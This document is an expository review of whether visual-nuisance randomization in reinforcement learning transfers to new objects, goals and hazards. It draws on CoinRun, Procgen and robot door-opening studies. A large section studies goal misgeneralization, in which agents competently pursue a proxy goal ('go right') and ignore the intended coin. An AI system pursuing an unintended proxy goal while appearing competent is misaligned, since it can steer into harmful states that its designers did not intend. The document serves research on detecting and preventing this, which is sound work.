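# Whether robustness to randomized visual nuisances carries over to new objects, goals and hazards

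## Visual nuisances, semantic novelty and the two ways an agent can fail

Visual robustness is an artificial agent's ability to keep acting well when the look of a scene changes. The agent may be a robot arm, a self-driving car or a program that plays a video game, so long as it chooses its actions from images. *Visual nuisances* are features of those images, such as texture, lighting or background, that should not affect what the agent does. Engineers commonly vary them at random during training so that the agent does not tie an action to a particular wall colour or lamp position. Other changes alter what the agent ought to do, such as an unfamiliar object on the table, a destination that has moved or a danger that was absent from training. Researchers in reinforcement learning, robotics and AI safety have all studied such changes, but they use different terms, so the definitions need some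 care.

### How an agent learns to act from images

Most of these agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, in practice a neural network with adjustable weights. Training changes the weights to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less.

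CoinRun, a platform game from OpenAI, is a simple example of the loop. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a character that starts at the far left of a map and has 1,000 time steps to collect a coin at the far right. Obstacles and pits along the way kill the character on contact. A program generates each *level*, one instance of the environment with its own layout and appearance. It picks the appearance from 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles.

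The agent is not told what a coin is. It receives only pixels and, at the end of a successful run, a reward. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, call the image an indirect representation of the underlying state. A single frame does not show which way an obstacle is moving, so designers often feed the network several consecutive frames at once. The policy has to extract the useful facts from these images, and the reward is its only guide to which facts are useful.

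Many robot policies instead learn from recorded demonstrations, copying the action an expert took in each situation. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, turns images and a written instruction into actions and usually learns this way. The difficulty remains, because a network can copy an expert using any feature that happens to correlate with the expert's choices.

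*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a clear case of this in the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earned reward for moving to the right. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's choice, picked out the on-screen timer and the clouds. Both track progress, because the timer runs and the background slides backwards as the character advances. When the researchers hid everything except the scoreboard, the agent could still reach the same training reward. Such a policy plays well only as long as the timer keeps matching the terrain.

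Song and colleagues model the image as o = h(f(s), g(s)), where s is the game state, f(s) is the part of the image that matters in every level (the character, the monsters), g(s) is the irrelevant part that varies between levels, and h combines the two. If g(s) also carries information about s, many policies fit the training levels equally well. In a linear version with a single training level, the policy can split its weight between f(s) and g(s) in any proportion and still choose the same actions. The good policies can be told from the bad ones only when the background changes. Lee and colleagues created the same problem for an image classifier by training it on bright dogs and dark cats and testing it on the reverse, so brightness alone was enough to classify the training images perfectly.

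### Data augmentation and domain randomization

*Data augmentation* means altering the images an agent trains on without changing the task. Random cropping is the usual example. In Laskin and colleagues' version, the simulator renders a frame of 100 by 100 pixels and the training program cuts out an 84 by 84 patch at a random position, using the same position for every frame in a stack so that motion stays visible. This moves the robot slightly left or right in the image without changing what it should do.

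The method depends on that last condition, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) call optimality invariance in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. If o is the observation, τ the alteration and π the best policy, then π(τ(o)) = π(o), and the expected return is also the same. Mirroring an image can break the condition. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a flip swaps left and right, so the reward for moving left now belongs to moving right. *Invariance* in general means giving the same output when a particular feature of the input changes, and someone has to choose that feature.

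*Domain randomization* acts earlier, inside the simulator, by drawing its settings at random during training. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network only on crude simulated images, aiming for it to locate real objects on a table. For each training image they drew new textures for the table, floor, robot and objects, changed the number and position of the lights, added up to ten distractor objects, and shifted the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres. They hypothesized that, with enough variety in the simulated images, the real world would look to the network like one more variation.

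The term has since broadened. In the narrow sense, only appearance varies, as in *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, which randomizes the colour and strength of lights and the materials of surfaces. In the broad sense, layout, physics or object positions vary too. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for varying a robot's dynamics, actuation and starting states as well as its camera images, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses it for training on randomly generated grid worlds. Even Tobin and colleagues varied object positions, so their method was not purely visual.

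If a simulator keeps moving the goal during training, the agent practices finding it in new places. Finding a moved goal in the test is therefore not evidence that learning to ignore wallpaper helped.

### The same pixels in two tasks

Whether a feature is a nuisance depends on the task. Turning red patches of an image green is harmless on the door of a parked car, but on a traffic light it changes "stop" into "go". *Planckian Jitter* (2022) lists car colour as irrelevant to recognising vehicles, but treats colour as critical for telling birds or vegetables apart. *TigAug* (2025), a method for testing traffic light detectors, includes the red-to-green edit. It has to change the label along with the hue, because keeping the old label would train the detector to treat red and green as the same. It also turns the lamp upside down so that the red bulb stays at the top.

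Robot researchers often face this choice. Tobin and colleagues could give their objects random colours because the detector had to identify them by size and shape alone. In *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023) had to restrict object colours because one of their tasks was to stack a red cube on a green one. They randomized the textures of the robot, table, wall and floor, but varied object colours only within a range wide enough to cover the mismatch between simulated and real colours and narrow enough that no cube could be mistaken for another. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, studied both situations with one robot. In one task it drops a red ball into a bin, and in the other it must pick the red or the blue of two otherwise identical balls.

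Some misjudgements about relevance are harder to spot. Ma and colleagues give the style of the background buildings, the colour of the car and the number of people walking at the roadside as examples of task-irrelevant features in driving. The first two seem safe to ignore, but the number of pedestrians does not, since a careful driver slows down on a crowded street. A policy that had become invariant to that number would no longer respond to a sign of danger.

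### Semantic novelty

*Semantic novelty* is a change in what the right action is, or in what an object means for the task. It comes in three kinds.

- **New object:** a robot that learned to lift blocks has to lift a mug, which it should take by the handle.
- **New goal:** a delivery robot that always drove to the loading bay has to bring a parcel to the front desk.
- **New hazard:** a car that trained on empty roads meets a child running after a ball.

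These kinds of novelty can overlap, since a new object may also be a hazard. Not everything unfamiliar counts as semantic novelty. For example, a block in an unseen shade of blue needs the same grip as any other block.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for which changes an agent can ignore. The test takes the agent that was optimal before the change and computes its regret afterwards, which is the loss from its action minus the loss from the best available action. If the regret is zero, the agent can ignore the novelty. For a cart that must balance a pole, moderate changes in gravity cause the old optimal agent no regret, but a steady sideways force does, because it changes which way the cart should push. The test applies to an optimal agent, though. In the ordinary nuisance problem, a trained agent that relies on the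 colour of the floor may fail after a repaint even where the optimal agent's regret is zero.

It also helps to ask which part of the environment has changed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the starting state, the dynamics, the observation and the reward. For a self-driving car, the starting state varies with location, the dynamics with road surface, the observation with weather and daylight, and the reward with destination. Visual nuisances are changes to the observation, while semantic novelty can come from changes to any of the other parts.

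When a goal moves, the rule for earning reward stays the same and the agent can in principle see the new location, but replacing the goal changes the rule. Kirk and colleagues note that the policy then often needs some indication of the new goal, because otherwise no single policy could solve every version of the task. Failure without that indication is therefore little evidence of a defect in the agent.

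Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. *NovGrid* (2022), a grid world for testing how agents respond to novelty, changes the rules but deliberately keeps the agent's mission fixed. For example, a door that used to need one key might now need two. The door still counts as semantic novelty under the definition above, because it is a familiar object with a new meaning.

### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

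When an agent scores badly in a scene that is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data or levels it was trained on, the score alone does not show why. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish *capability failure*, in which the agent no longer acts competently in the new situation, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which it still acts competently but pursues an unintended goal.

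Langosco and colleagues presented this work at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, and their slides illustrate both kinds of failure with CoinRun. For capability failure, they alter the contrast of the image, which corrupts what the agent sees but leaves the game unchanged. For goal misgeneralization, they move the coin, and the agent still plays skilfully but heads for the wrong place.

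Langosco and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a small grid world in which a policy has learned to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal. One kind of policy still walks reliably to the old goal location after the goal is moved, while a policy that had only memorized a route gets stuck when the start is moved. To tell these cases apart, they compute how probable a path is if it came from an agent pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, and if it came from a "device", a policy with no goal. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward together with a higher probability for the agent hypothesis. On the grid, the probability of being goal-directed was above 0.99 for the walk to the old goal and about 0.07 for the stuck walk. They concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so in their games they infer the goal from behaviour.

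Goal misgeneralization requires a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training as the intended one. A *distinguishing level* is one in which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse than pursuing the intended goal. If training contains no such level, the reward cannot favour one goal over the other, and the network learns whichever is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues add that training must also be varied enough to produce robust skills.

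They also argue that goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent with a wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one only has accidents. For a car, though, accidents are also serious. The two failures may also share a cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction as a sensible description of behaviour but points to an overlap in agents that plan by setting themselves targets. Such an agent needs capability to judge whether a target is reachable, and if it judges badly, it is also more likely to favour a wrong target.

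### The question

Does training for invariance to chosen appearance factors raise performance when the right action itself changes?

Robustness to randomized visual nuisances might carry over to new objects, goals and hazards, because a policy that cannot rely on the background has to rely on something else. If it relies on the coin, the door or the pedestrian, it may recognise them in a new place or role. Lee and colleagues hoped for something like this from their method, which scrambles the look of each image while trying to preserve its meaning.

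One argument against such transfer is that visual randomization can leave an agent pursuing a proxy goal. If the coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, repainting the walls does nothing to separate "reach the coin" from "reach the right-hand end". It may even give the agent the robust skills it needs to pursue the wrong goal well. Invariance to a randomized feature also becomes a handicap when the new task depends on that feature.

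A fair test compares two agents that differ only in whether their training randomized appearance, and gives both the same semantic change in a scene that otherwise looks familiar. It should measure the return each agent achieves. The drop in return from training to test is a popular alternative, but it can mislead because, as Kirk and colleagues observe, a policy that acts at random is likely to show no drop. The test should also record what each agent did, since an agent that acts incompetently can earn the same score as one that heads efficiently for the wrong object.

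## Unseen backgrounds and lighting: CoinRun themes and a door-opening humanoid

In experiments with games, mazes and robots, agents that trained on varied or scrambled images coped better than otherwise similar agents when the background, surfaces or lighting changed, often by a large margin. The task stayed the same, so these experiments don't show whether the benefit carries over to new objects, goals and hazards.

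### CoinRun as a test of memory

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* because researchers at the time usually trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, where a high score may reflect only memory. CoinRun generates each level from a number called a seed, so experimenters have an almost unlimited supply and can keep some levels back for testing. The agent earns reward only for reaching the coin, not for running to the right, although it has to run to the right to get there.

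Memorizing training levels was a serious problem. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new ones, and a gap was still noticeable with 16,000. Cobbe and colleagues narrowed the gap with several techniques, including a version of *cutout*, a data augmentation that covers parts of each image with randomly coloured rectangles.

Their test levels had new layouts but used the same set of backgrounds, grounds, characters and obstacles as the training levels. Lee and colleagues held some of these themes back for the test to find out what happens when the look is also new.

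### How network randomization works

The method, network randomization, puts one extra layer in front of the policy network. This layer is a small convolution that recomputes each pixel as a weighted sum of the pixels in a 3 by 3 window around it and outputs an image of the same size. The training program draws new random weights at every iteration, so a blue sky may come out orange in one iteration and nearly black in the next, with different textures each time. Because the window is small, objects keep their places and rough outlines.

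Training only on scrambled images can make learning harder, so with a probability of 10% the layer lets the image through unchanged. A second ingredient, the *feature-matching loss*, compares what the network computes from the clean and the scrambled version of the same frame. If s is the frame, f(s; φ) its scrambled version under random weights φ, and h the output of the policy network's second-to-last layer, training minimizes

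L = L_policy + β · ‖h(f(s; φ)) − h(s)‖²

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective, computed on scrambled frames. The second grows when the two versions of a frame produce different internal features, so it pushes the network towards invariance. Lee and colleagues gave the second term a small weight, β = 0.002.

The random layer stays in place during the test. The agent makes ten scrambled copies of each frame, each with different random weights, then computes action probabilities from each copy and averages them. Averaging makes the agent's behaviour depend less on any one draw of weights, and Lee and colleagues found little improvement beyond about ten copies.

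### One level, then 500

In the smaller CoinRun experiment, agents trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 100 million time steps on a single level with one desert background. The test changed only the background, to scenery such as seabeds and star fields. Plain PPO succeeded every time on the familiar background and 34.6% of the time on the new ones. Cutout raised this to 41.9% and colour jitter, which varies brightness, contrast and saturation, to 43.1%. Network randomization reached 78.1%, and 76.7% without the feature-matching loss, so the random layer accounted for nearly all of the gain.

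The larger experiment used 500 training levels with half of the themes and 1,000 test levels with the other half. Averaged over three training runs, network randomization succeeded on 58.7% of the test levels and cutout on 39.8%. These 2019 results are useful now for comparing the methods, since an agent that fails about two levels in five is hardly robust.

The coin lay at the right-hand end of all these levels, so we cannot tell from the success rates which goal the agents had learned. Lee and colleagues also mapped the parts of the image that most influenced each agent's choice. On the familiar background, the maps for both kinds of agent were concentrated on obstacles and coins. On unfamiliar backgrounds, the plain agent's map sometimes spread across the whole picture, while the map of the agent trained with network randomization stayed concentrated. This is encouraging, but it still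 doesn't show which goal the agents had learned, because a coin that always lies at the end of a level is also a good landmark for that end.

Lee and colleagues expected that a method that scrambles colours might fail when colour matters, so they built a version of CoinRun with a gold coin to collect and a silver coin to avoid. The agent still learned the task and did much better than plain PPO on new backgrounds. They suggest that it could use other information, such as the coins' location. The test changed only the background, so location remained a reliable guide. If the coins had swapped places, an agent that relied on location would have run to the wrong one. Randomizing colour may therefore have made this agent more dependent on position.

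Lee and colleagues also tested agents in a small 3D maze, where a single memorized route was less useful because the agent restarts from a random place after collecting the goal object. They trained agents on a fixed map and then changed the style of the walls and floors. Plain PPO scored 55.4 points after training with one combination of styles and 218.3 after training with 16 combinations, a form of domain randomization in the narrow sense. Network randomization scored 358.2 after training with only one combination. Although the walls and floors were unfamiliar, its agent had already practised reaching the same goal object from random starting places on the same map.

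### When brightness gives the answer away

Lee and colleagues' classifier, trained on bright dogs and dark cats, shows more directly how augmentation affects a false cue. Without augmentation, its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the training images to 40.3% on dark dogs and bright cats. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the network was still relying on brightness, which now matched the wrong animal.

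| Augmentation | Accuracy on dark dogs and bright cats |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| Cutout | 41.2% |
| Colour jitter | 43.5% |
| Inversion | 47.1% |
| Greyscale | 70.9% |
| Network randomization | 84.4% |

Most of these scores fit the rule that an augmentation removes a false cue when it disturbs that cue. Cutout hides parts of the animal and leaves the rest as bright as before. Colour jitter changes the brightness, but by at most half, which is probably too little to make a black cat look pale. A random convolution can turn light fur dark and dark fur light, and its effect changes at every iteration, so brightness stops predicting the label.

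The greyscale and inversion results fit this explanation less well. Greyscale averages the three colour channels, which leaves a pale dog pale, yet it helped a great deal. Hue may have been a second false cue, since the animals' coats differed in colour as well as brightness. Inversion turns the image into its negative half of the time, which should make brightness useless as a cue. But it hardly helped on average, and its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across three runs. The network may have learned to recognise negatives and apply the opposite rule to them. If so, disturbing a cue works only when the disturbance is too varied for the network to undo.

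An augmentation that works well against one false cue may do nothing against another. Greyscale came second in the dogs-and-cats test, but in the single-level CoinRun experiment it scored 26.9%, below plain PPO. It also helps if the designer knows the cue. Lee and colleagues report that an earlier method reached 90.3% on dogs and cats, but it used the bright and dark categories themselves and a network pretrained on other images.

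None of the augmentations in the table moves the coin in CoinRun, so by the same rule the coin's position at the right-hand end of the level should remain a cue.

### A humanoid robot opens doors

Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, applied the same idea to far more realistic images and a much harder physical task. They trained a humanoid robot, entirely in simulation, to open doors and walk through them using an ordinary colour camera without depth sensing. A "teacher" policy learned the task with access to facts that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact position of the handle. A "student" policy learned to imitate the teacher from camera images, then trained further without the teacher, using a reward based mainly on whether it got through the door.

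During training, the simulator replaced the material of some surface in the scene about once a second. It drew the surroundings and lighting from more than 5,000 panoramic images of indoor and outdoor places at various times of day. The domain randomization also covered the size and weight of the door, the height of the handle and the resistance of the hinge. To isolate the effect of appearance, Xue and colleagues compared six visual settings. The table gives the success rates as percentages, each from 120 trials.

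| Surfaces in training | Lighting varied? | Push door, lever | Pull door, lever | Push door, bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | No | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Random solid colours | Yes | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| 10% of materials | No | 58.3 | 50.8 | 76.7 |
| 10% of materials | Yes | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| All materials | No | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| All materials | Yes | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 |

The robot's success rate rose from 5–20% without visual randomization to 81–86% with all of it. Solid colours and varied lighting, the combination used in earlier work such as that of Tobin and colleagues, gave most of the improvement. Realistic materials added another 15 to 18 percentage points. Lighting mattered most for the pull door, the hardest of the three, where it raised success from 55.8% to 80.8%. Using all the materials instead of a tenth of them changed success by only 3 to 8 points, which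 could partly be chance with 120 trials per figure.

These trials used surface textures that the policy had not seen in training, but the three kinds of door were the same. The robot always started one metre away, facing within about 17 degrees of the middle of the door, and succeeded if it reached a point one metre beyond the frame. The trials did not include a sliding door, a choice between two doors, or a door that the robot should have left shut.

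The policy also worked on real doors in places that were not in its training. It succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert human operators who controlled the same robot through a virtual-reality headset and 60% for inexperienced ones. This is strong evidence that randomizing appearance in training can transfer a skill from simulation to the real world, though the test covered only the skill that the robot had practised.

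### Appearance robustness in 2025 and 2026

Robustness to appearance remains an unsolved problem, despite the success on doors. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built *KAGE-Bench*, a platform game that can change one visual feature at a time while keeping the physics and rewards fixed. They trained a standard PPO agent on one look and tested it on another. Success fell from 90% to 42% on average when the background changed, from 82% to 16% with new lighting effects and from 83% to 11% with filters such as a shift in hue. Changing the appearance of the agent's own character reduced success less, from 76% to 60%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they use the best score each run reached at any point in training.

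Variety in training helped here too, at least with backgrounds. Agents trained on a black background succeeded 90% of the time there but only 7% of the time on a purple one. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds succeeded 80% of the time on those colours and 65% on purple, lime and indigo. Agents trained on three photographs did equally well on a new one. Training with random coloured rectangles, much like those Cobbe and colleagues used, improved results on seven of the eight hardest changes but left large gaps. It raised success from 6% to 34% when seven shapes that looked just like the agent's character appeared on screen, but only from 1% to 3% when the hue shifted by 180 degrees.

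An augmentation can also destroy information that the agent needs. Agents trained with random cropping and resizing never learned this game. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that the augmentation disturbed the on-screen distances that an agent uses to time its jumps.

They also prove a result that makes clear what invariance can and cannot guarantee. Let s be the true state of the game, o the image on the screen and ξ the visual settings. The settings determine how likely each image is in a given state, written O_ξ(o | s), and the policy π chooses an action a from the image. The policy's effective behaviour in state s is then

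π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

Playing from images under settings ξ gives the same expected return as following π_ξ in the underlying game. If the agent is perfectly invariant, π_ξ is the same for all settings, and so is its expected return. This guarantee holds as long as the underlying game stays the same. If the rewards or dynamics change, the invariant agent still behaves identically under all visual settings, but its behaviour may be wrong under all of them.

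A high success rate may not even reflect skill at the original task. In this game, a policy that always presses "right" and "jump" reaches the end 59% of the time without using any visual input. Its return is very low because jumping reduces reward, so Cherepanov and colleagues recommend reading success and return together.

Simulated robot arms show a similar weakness. Brown and Berseth (2025), in *SegDAC*, tested agents on eight manipulation tasks with up to 12 kinds of visual change. At the hardest level, two methods designed for visual robustness lost 59% of their normal performance, and a popular method that relies on small random image shifts lost over 90%. Some changes were designed to confuse the agent, such as making the table the same colour as the cube to be moved. The robot still had to do the same thing with the same cube, so these changes are not semantic novelty in the sense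 used here, although Brown and Berseth call them semantic perturbations.

Their own method uses no augmentation. Pretrained vision models divide the image into objects, guided by a few words such as "robot", "cube" and "background", and the policy works from a separate description of each object. At the hardest level, the method's return was 88% higher than the best rival's. With this approach, the designer names the things that matter rather than varying everything else. An unnamed object could therefore be a problem, though the tests did not cover this.

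*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for agents that plan ahead with a learned model of how a scene will develop. Half of the images in each batch are only slightly shifted, while the other half also have an unrelated photograph blended into them. The model has to make the same predictions from both. Blending photographs into every image roughly halved performance on two simple control tasks, so more randomization is not always better. A variant with random convolutions, a descendant of network randomization, also generalized well, but the blended photographs worked better.

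Across seven kinds of visual change, the method averaged 778 points on a set of simple control tasks, compared with 752 for the best rival and 599 for the planner it builds on. On robot manipulation, scores were much lower but the lead was wider, at 132 points against 92 and 40. Most rival methods scored close to zero in the harder scenes. On two of the manipulation tasks, opening a door and putting a peg in a hole, the new method's average fell from 332 points in the easiest scenes to 146 in the most extreme ones. Unseen camera rotations remain difficult for it, and Park and colleagues leave changes to the task itself for future work.

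## CoinRun with the coin moved

The CoinRun experiments described so far left the coin at the right-hand end of every level. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training agents on levels with many different backgrounds and characters. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over pits, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Two other research groups found the same behaviour. The failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

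### The experiment

Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a set of 16 games that OpenAI built to measure how well agents cope with new levels. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels generated at the "hard" setting. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which ended the episode. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training, but in the test it was at a random place that the character could reach.

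The screen shows only the character's surroundings, so the coin is usually out of sight when a level begins. Even an agent that seeks the coin has to run right to find it. For most of a training level, then, "reach the coin" and "go right" require the same actions. The two goals lead to different actions in the test, when a coin comes into view in the middle of the level.

When the coin was moved, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. Training runs with different random seeds gave the same result. The agents scored badly but played competently, so Langosco and colleagues classify the failure as goal misgeneralization rather than capability failure.

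One possible objection to that label is that the agent's failure may be partly a lack of skill. Training levels give it little reason to practise moving left, so it may be bad at going back for a coin it has overshot. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) addresses this possibility by requiring in its definition that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new situation, if necessary after a little further training. The objection has some force when the coin is behind the character, but much less when the agent jumps over a coin directly ahead, because touching that coin takes no new skill.

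### Coins collected by accident

A character running right passes close to many of the places where a coin might be, so it will touch some coins without aiming for them. To interpret the percentage of coins an agent collects, we need to know what percentage it would collect if it ignored them.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent with the same number of levels and time steps as Langosco and colleagues, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. That figure alone is weak evidence of success at the intended goal, because a crude policy that ignored the image and switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected 55.50%. If a perfect player would collect every coin, the trained agent closed only about 8% of the gap between the crude policy and perfect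 play.

The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be sampling error, which is only about 0.2 points with 50,000 levels. But the gap doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin. The crude policy runs into monsters and lava and gets stuck, while the trained agent often avoids them and so passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole gap, and the agent's behaviour supports them. In one level, it jumps against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lies in plain view behind it.

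A crude policy is therefore a poor stand-in for a skilled agent that ignores coins. A better baseline is the same agent tested with the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues made this comparison after reproducing the failure with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that had memory, unlike the one Langosco and colleagues used. They averaged results over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they collected visible coins almost entirely by accident.

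Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as their baseline, but they found a difference. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it less often than expected from the baseline, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat.

| Study | Baseline | Result for agents that trained with the coin at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | A policy that treats the coin as invisible | Missed the coin less often than the baseline |
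| Shah and colleagues | The same agents with an invisible coin | Nearly identical reward |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A crude policy that moves right | Collected 59.13% of coins, against 55.50% |

The disagreement may come from differences in the learning algorithms, the networks or the scoring. Langosco and colleagues counted a goal failure only when the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level, whereas Armstrong and colleagues counted coins. They note that their scores differ quite a bit from the earlier ones, and that one of the earlier researchers confirmed the difference in baselines. Some of these agents may have had a weak tendency to move toward the coin, but none did so reliably.

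### Going right or going to the wall

If the agents weren't seeking the coin, they must have learned something else that worked in training. The coin always lay beside a tall wall, so "go to the wall" fits the training levels as well as "go right" does. Langosco and colleagues examined both parts of the PPO agent to find out which it had learned. The *actor* is the policy that chooses actions. The *critic* estimates future reward from the current image. During training, these estimates help judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but the actor plays without them afterwards.

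The critic was tested on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. On average, it gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage. Being near the end of a level predicted reward well in training, because the coin was always there.

To test the actor, they replaced the end wall with one the character could pass through. An actor that had learned to go to the wall should have stopped there or turned back. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and ran straight through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right.

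The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxy goals, even though they shared an image-processing network. A designer who inspected only the critic would have been wrong about where the agent was heading.

The critic test is also a reason to be cautious about maps of influential pixels. Langosco and colleagues' maps for the critic highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but they sometimes highlighted the coin even though it had no significant effect on the critic's average estimate. The coins highlighted in Lee and colleagues' maps are therefore weak evidence that their agents were seeking the coin.

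In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with PPO on ordinary levels and tested it on levels where the coin had been moved. The agent's choice of action became unusually uncertain most often at the far right wall, where the level did not end as it had in training, and only rarely at the misplaced coin.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a helper network to decide, at each step, whether an expert agent should take over. A helper given the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another helper, given only the features in the original agent's second-to-last layer, called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. They suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

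That is a strong conclusion to draw from indirect evidence. Many of the moved coins lay on ledges, so the helper could do very well by calling the expert near ledges, with little use of information about the coin even if the features contained it. Trying to read the coin's position directly from the features would be a more convincing test. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that an agent will learn to recognise the coin if it can't rely on the background. This agent trained on a game with changing backgrounds and apparently did well there without recognising the coin.

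### 9,180 appearances and one coin position

The original release of CoinRun, which Lee and colleagues used, shows how much visual variety a game can have without separating the two goals. If the program chooses independently among its 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles, the number of possible appearances is

34 × 6 × 5 × 9 = 9,180.

Suppose an agent trains on all 9,180 appearances, with the coin at the right-hand end each time. A policy that seeks the coin and an equally skilful policy that just goes right would both earn the full reward in every appearance. They would still earn equal rewards if doubling the number of backgrounds raised the total to 18,360 appearances, but a single level with the coin on a side ledge can make their rewards differ.

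A short formula shows what matters. Suppose the coin lies away from the end in a share ε of the training levels. On those levels, the coin-seeking policy collects it with probability p, and the right-going policy touches it by accident with probability q. If the two policies do equally well on all other levels, the average advantage of seeking the coin is

Δ = 10 · ε · (p − q)

points per episode. The number of appearances is not in the formula. If ε is zero, then Δ is zero, however varied the scenery.

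Langosco and colleagues ran their moved-coin experiments on the later Procgen release, so the figure of 9,180 does not apply to their agents, but the training images did vary. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, the program selects the backgrounds and other artwork in every game. In CoinRun, this includes the background, the colour of the character and the theme of the walls, all of which *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had to fix to create training levels with a fixed look. The software's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, lists varied backgrounds and unrestricted themes as the defaults, and the training settings that Langosco and colleagues published change neither.

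The program also varied the platforms, crates and obstacles. The agents therefore trained under something close to domain randomization in the broad sense, except that the coin never moved. Langosco and colleagues conclude that this diversity is not enough to prevent goal misgeneralization and that training needs a different kind of diversity.

The formula describes only what the reward favours, though. When two goals earn the same reward, Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn the proxy goal instead of the intended one if the proxy depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. Going right is simple in this sense because the network doesn't have to recognise a coin.

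Visual randomization could change which goal is easier to learn. If everything else changes appearance, a coin that always looks the same might become easier to pick out. Or "go right" might become even easier to learn, because it works in any scenery. Both goals earn the same reward in training, so the reward can't be used to predict which effect would be stronger.

### A few moved coins in training

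Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran past the coin to the end far less often, and higher percentages reduced this failure further.

The average incentive at 2% is small. If p is 1 and q is about 0.55, as the crude policy of Armstrong and colleagues would suggest, Δ is 0.09 points out of 10. But the incentive is concentrated in a few episodes. An agent that runs past a moved coin and never returns gets 0 points instead of 10, which gives the learning algorithm a clear signal.

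The number of episodes with a moved coin is also large. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, as in the original game, then 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 episodes, of which about 4,000 would have a moved coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies the harder case in which levels that reveal the intended goal are rarer.

The agents had practised with moved coins, so this improvement doesn't show visual robustness carrying over to a moved goal. Shah and colleagues came closer to testing generalization by training agents with the coin at a random position in the rightmost 20% of the level. These agents went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. In videos on the companion website, *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with the coin only at the end runs there and stays until time runs out, while one trained with the wider range collects the coin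 and still dodges monsters.

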